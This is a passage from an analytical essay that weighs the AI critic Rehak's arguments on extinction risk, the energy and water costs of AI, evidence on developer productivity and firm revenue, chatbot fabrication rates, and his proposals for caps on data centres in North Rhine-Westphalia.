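Bareis and colleagues give some support to Rehak's suspicion of the academic writing on extinction. In September 2024, they searched two large databases of scholarly articles for work on AI and existential risk. At least two reviewers closely read each of 110 papers, and they kept 81. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

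Many of the papers also tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. One author defined intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another expected AI to develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. Some of the people who predict disaster therefore use a definition of AGI much like Rehak's demanding one, so his is not a straw man.

The review does less damage to the stronger arguments. Bareis and colleagues limited it to articles in indexed journals, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The reviewers are also fairly close to Rehak, who cites earlier work by Bareis on how governments talk about AI. They hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That should make readers cautious about both confident predictions of doom and Rehak's flat statement that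 extinction is not to be expected.

### Longtermism

Rehak does not discuss longtermism by name in the 2021 chapter, the 2023 essay or the 2025 paper, and he seems not to have done so in any talk or interview. His best-documented recent talks are about war. Other critics have made longtermism their main target. In 2023 Menhard interviewed Émile P. Torres for netzpolitik.org in *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Torres regards longtermism as a dangerous ideology and as the central school of thought of technology billionaires like Elon Musk. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group it with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The T stands for transhumanism, which Rehak criticised in 2021, but that does not commit him to their account of the other movements.

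Rehak's argument is about facts, whereas longtermism is a moral view. If there were no chance of extinction by AI, longtermists would have no reason to worry about it. But "not to be expected" can also mean "unlikely", and people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. As Bareis and colleagues note, analysts usually calculate a risk as the size of the loss times its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Rehak gives no probability, so it is unclear whether he thinks the chance is 5 percent or one in a billion, and most of the practical disagreement depends on this.

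### The harms he puts first

Rehak wants society to negotiate the effects that AI already has. These include changes in the labour market, the growing power of a few companies, and exploitative supply chains for data, especially in the Global South. He also lists personalised surveillance, spam and fraud, military use, rising energy consumption, the commercial use of other people's cultural works, a neo-colonial distribution of the world's computing infrastructure, and the careless use of AI in welfare, lending, hiring and the courts.

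Some critics on the left think that exposing hype does little against such harms. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as the promise that a tool can do something it cannot, and argue that the tool's failure to do it often does not matter. For example, an American programme uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners for their political speech. It will flag the wrong people, but a government that wants to frighten people into silence benefits when nobody can tell who will be next. Similarly, an employer can use the threat of replacement to hold down wages even if the software is mediocre, just as cheap furniture took over the market despite being worse than what it replaced.

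This is a strong objection to anyone who stops at "it doesn't work". Rehak usually goes further. He writes that fear of mass unemployment benefits corporations because frightened workers accept lower pay, which is close to what Blix and Glimmer say about wages. His work on Lavender covers a system that the army used despite its errors. But the objection applies to his section on "general purpose", where he infers from poor output that the models have few uses, because a company may be happy with poor output if it is cheap enough.

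AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes a middle position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, as Rehak does, and want to direct attention to accountability. Unlike him, they also say they take long-term risks from highly powerful AI seriously, a position compatible with Rehak's view of responsibility.

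### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Rehak and many other critics assume that attention is limited, so a public worried about extinction will neglect surveillance or unfair welfare decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. The experiment by Hou and colleagues is consistent with this, since their warning texts made readers more negative about AI's effect on society in general.

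Both experiments measured what members of the public think shortly after reading. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, crowding out could still happen in a parliament, which has a fixed number of hearings, or a ministry, which has a fixed budget. Bareis and colleagues report the critics' view that proposals about future catastrophes have steered American policy away from present problems. They also note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Neither observation shows that a present harm received less attention as a result. The European Union's AI Act, which legislators agreed three months after her speech, covers software for hiring, credit and welfare as well as the systemic risks of the largest models.

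Rehak's more specific charge is that such talk hides the organisations responsible. This is true of the 2023 extinction statement, a single sentence that names no company, although Altman signed it while his company was building the technology. But the charge does not fit SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The justification for the bill was the danger of catastrophe, yet it would have required companies to test their models and made them legally liable. California's governor vetoed it in 2024.

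## The argument about what AI costs and delivers, 2024 to 2026

Rehak has written about AI's energy consumption mostly in response to the claim that AI will be a "game-changer" in the fight against climate change. Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, accepts that AI has many environmental uses, such as sorting waste and detecting pollution, but expects it to do more harm than good if it continues on its current path. He reposted the essay in March 2025 with a longer abstract but the same text.

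Rehak sorts the costs into three "materialities", a term he applies broadly to anything AI uses up or depends on. The first is physical and includes energy, water, cobalt and lithium, along with the damage from mining and disposal. The second is informational. AI systems need large amounts of current data, which favours organisations that already have a lot of it, and their results are only approximate. The third is social and covers the poorly paid people who collect and label data and the communities that live near mines and electronic waste. He says these costs fall mainly on the Global South, while most of the benefits go to the Global North.

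Rehak does not quantify the costs or the benefits, so his claim of "more harm than good" is a judgement. Most of the costs he describes come from very large systems such as ChatGPT, while most of the benefits come from small ones that do a single job. Grouping both types of system under the name "AI" is the kind of loose usage he criticises elsewhere. He separates them under the heading "small is beautiful", where he recommends small models built for one purpose, and no AI when ordinary statistics would work about as well.

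### Information and action

Rehak also doubts that a lack of information holds up climate policy. In *Artificial Intelligence for Real Sustainability*, Rehak (2023) proposed testing any new project by asking whether the data from AI will close a gap in knowledge and so allow action. If people already know enough to act, he thinks the project wastes resources and gives politicians an excuse to wait. He later called the results of such projects "unformation". He jokes that a truly intelligent machine would probably recommend measures people already know about, such as renewable energy and cities built for bicycles.

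The test works well for a city that orders another parking study while putting off a decision about cars, but less well where AI controls something. A grid that runs on wind and solar power constantly needs new forecasts, and a political decision to build wind farms increases that need.

*The Problem of Sustainable AI* (Schütze, 2024), a critical article that Rehak quotes, summarises the case made by AI's supporters that it could cut emissions or save resources in industry, farming, building, city planning and transport. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing applications could reduce emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent of the energy sector's total, several times what it expected data centres to emit. But the agency saw no momentum that would ensure such adoption.

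Rehak answers with his argument about "apolitical optimisation", this time using city traffic as his example. He argues that AI can only carry out what society has already decided, and that under present conditions "sustainable AI" is a placebo that keeps business as usual going. The agency's caveat about adoption gives him some support. However, a 5 percent cut would still be real even if the economic system stayed the same, and it would not require building more chatbots.

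### The rebound effect

He also expects rebound effects to cancel most savings. A rebound effect is the rise in use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. If a company halves the energy a chatbot uses per query and people then send three times as many queries, total energy use rises by half. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when total use rises despite a gain in efficiency.

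A rise in total energy use does not prove that efficiency caused it, because people also use chatbots more as the chatbots improve. If queries would have doubled anyway, total energy use would also have doubled without the efficiency gain, so the engineers still saved energy even though the total rose by half. The studies Rehak cites date from 2020 to 2022 and deal with digital technology in general. They give him a reason to expect a rebound from AI but no way to estimate its size. Reducing consumption still requires limiting the total, whatever caused the rise.

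### Energy and water in the statement to parliament

Rehak presented this reasoning to a commission of inquiry of the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, on 5 March 2026. The Weizenbaum Institute published his written statement in July. In it he proposes a proportionality test that weighs the uncertain gains from generative AI against the electricity, water, land and raw materials it uses. He grants that it has useful applications, though few, and asks whether they justify this use of resources. He says he cannot settle that question in the statement, but he calls a strategy based on generative AI a great economic and ecological risk.

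Several of Rehak's cost figures are wrong. He writes that a 100-word email written with ChatGPT, including a few rounds of correction, uses about 140 watt-hours, enough to run an electric kettle for about four minutes. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. At those rates, even an email with ten rounds of correction would use less than 4 watt-hours.

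Both companies have an interest in reporting low numbers, and the energy used by a typical request reveals little about the heaviest ones. Rehak cites tests in which some "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, used up to 500 times as much energy. An AI agent that writes software for hours could well use more than 140 watt-hours, but generating a short email does not.

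Rehak's figure for Microsoft's water use is too low by a factor of 1,000. He says the company used 7.8 million litres in 2023, twice as much as the year before, and that all the world's data centres used about 175 billion litres. Microsoft's share would then be 0.004 percent, which is implausible for one of the largest operators. Microsoft reports its water use in cubic metres, and 7.8 million cubic metres is 7.8 billion litres, or about 4.5 percent of his total. The company used about 6.4 million cubic metres the year before, so its use rose by a little over a fifth rather than doubling. Microsoft's figures cover the whole company, not just AI.

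Rehak also writes that Google's energy use rose by 48 percent between 2019 and 2023. That was the rise in its greenhouse gas emissions, as Davis and Stoneman report in *The Energized Enclosure of AI* and as the title of a news article in Rehak's 2024 bibliography shows. Google's electricity use roughly doubled in those years, so the lower figure weakened his case.

Legislators should not repeat these numbers, but Rehak's proposals depend more on data centres' total electricity use, which grid operators have to supply however little energy one email takes. He puts that total at about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, more than 20 percent of Ireland's and about 25 percent of Frankfurt's.

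### Programmers with and without AI

Rehak relies partly on a trial by METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do, for evidence of AI's gains. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

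Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. This supports Rehak's warning that users' own reports are unreliable. But Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might be specific to experts working on large, familiar projects, and that later models might speed up even those experts.

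METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results nine days before Rehak's hearing, and he does not mention them. The returning developers now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero, so the estimates alone do not prove that AI saved time.

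METR thinks these results probably understate the speedup from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that it could not tell from its data by how much.

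Rehak also claims that reasoning models and AI agents do not change the basic problems, because benefits and problems grow together. Newer evidence makes the first claim hard to maintain. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the improvement from one model to the next rather than the total benefit of using AI.

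In ordinary companies the gains are smaller and harder to interpret. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Engineers who took up coding agents completed about 24 percent more pull requests (packages of changes to a program) than they otherwise would have. But the engineers chose whether to use the tools, Microsoft sells one of the two tools, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean better software.

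MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a study in which developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent but released only 30 percent more software, and downloads did not rise to match. The work of checking code may partly explain the gap. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that, after agents arrived, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back. This is consistent with Rehak's argument that language models are useful mainly to people who can judge the result.

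### Companies and revenue

The other large study Rehak uses is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Central banks and universities surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Rehak quotes an earlier version, which gave that share as "over 80%". The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

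This is good evidence that AI had changed little in most firms by the start of 2026. But it relies on people's own reports, which Rehak distrusts when they come from enthusiastic users, and the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US central bank, reached a similar conclusion from other data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judged that the effect on US productivity was still small, based mostly on work they finished in June. So Rehak's scepticism about the wider economy has held up better than his scepticism about programming.

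His claim that AI has no viable business model has held up worst. He quotes Altman's 2019 admission that OpenAI had no idea how it might ever earn revenue, and adds that little seems to have changed in seven years. But by July 2026, when the institute published the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its current rate. Professional-level forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

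A company with high revenue can still lose money if its computers cost more than its customers pay, and Rehak also cites a loss of at least 10 billion euros at OpenAI in a single quarter of 2025. He could fairly have said that the profits were uncertain. The sales show only that many customers think the product is worth its price, which may not account for all the harm to the environment.

### Fabrication

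Rehak believes that businesses cannot sensibly use language models where quality matters, because false statements result from the models' statistical design and cannot simply be corrected. His example is Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on child abuse trials for years. When someone searched for Bernklau's name, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot described him as a convicted abuser. Rehak attributes this to Bernklau's name often appearing near mentions of such crimes in the texts.

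Rehak supports the general claim with tests of news answers, and again gets some details wrong. He writes that the European Broadcasting Union found 40 percent of chatbots' answers to be false. In its 2025 study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers and found significant problems in 45 percent, a figure that includes answers with missing or misleading sources. About 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. In an earlier BBC test, 51 percent of answers had significant problems, and 19 percent of the answers that cited the BBC contained factual errors. Rehak says the BBC worked with Apple on this test, but according to the article he cites, the research followed a fiasco with Apple's own news summaries.

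More recent measurements show that developers can limit fabrication. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them admit that they do not know. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it fails to answer correctly, not the percentage of all its answers that are false. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its more capable successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November the firm measured 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

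If two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 4 percent rate answers one or two of the other 40 falsely and declines to answer the rest. The one with a 59 percent rate gives about 24 false answers. These are all language models, so their common design cannot explain the difference. But no rate was zero, and the step from Argon to Carbon shows that a better model can also guess more. A public authority buying a chatbot could demand a low rate, which would be more useful than a ban or a promise that the problem will go away.

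A company that uses AI should also expect to pay for the remaining errors. Rehak recalls a Canadian airline whose chatbot offered a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but it lost the case.

### Standards, caps and a ranking of uses

Rehak's first proposal to the parliament is binding efficiency standards for data centres. German law already uses one such measure, power usage effectiveness, which is a centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. He wants a similar limit for water, because operators can save electricity on cooling by evaporating more water. A centre can meet both standards and still double its consumption, so his second proposal is absolute caps on consumption and emissions. Third, the state would rank uses within the caps, with climate research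 and medicine first and entertainment much later. He is wary of marketing because successful advertising leads people to buy more, which uses further resources.

The caps follow from Rehak's argument about rebound, but they would work even if he has overestimated that effect. They make most sense for local limits such as groundwater and grid capacity. A cap in one German state might not help the climate, because it could move a data centre elsewhere, perhaps to a country with more coal power. The European Union already limits the total emissions of its power stations through tradable permits, so a new data centre in Cologne mainly raises the price of those permits. Rehak's claim that prices do not adequately reflect environmental costs is more convincing for water and mining than for European electricity.

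The ranking would be harder to enforce. The same model may help a doctor one minute and an advertising agency the next, and the operator can tell these uses apart only by looking at what its customers do. Requiring operators to do this would create the kind of surveillance that Rehak has opposed for years. The state could avoid the problem by ranking customers instead of queries, but it would then be treating a hospital's advertising as medicine.

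A ranking would be easiest to apply to publicly funded computers such as JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, North Rhine-Westphalia, where applicants have to explain what they want to calculate before they get time on the machine. Rehak supports subsidised access for small and medium-sized companies, and wants independent, non-commercial studies of which fields suit statistical systems at all. He would spend North Rhine-Westphalia's remaining money on open standards and on alternatives to the foreign cloud services that the state's offices already depend on.
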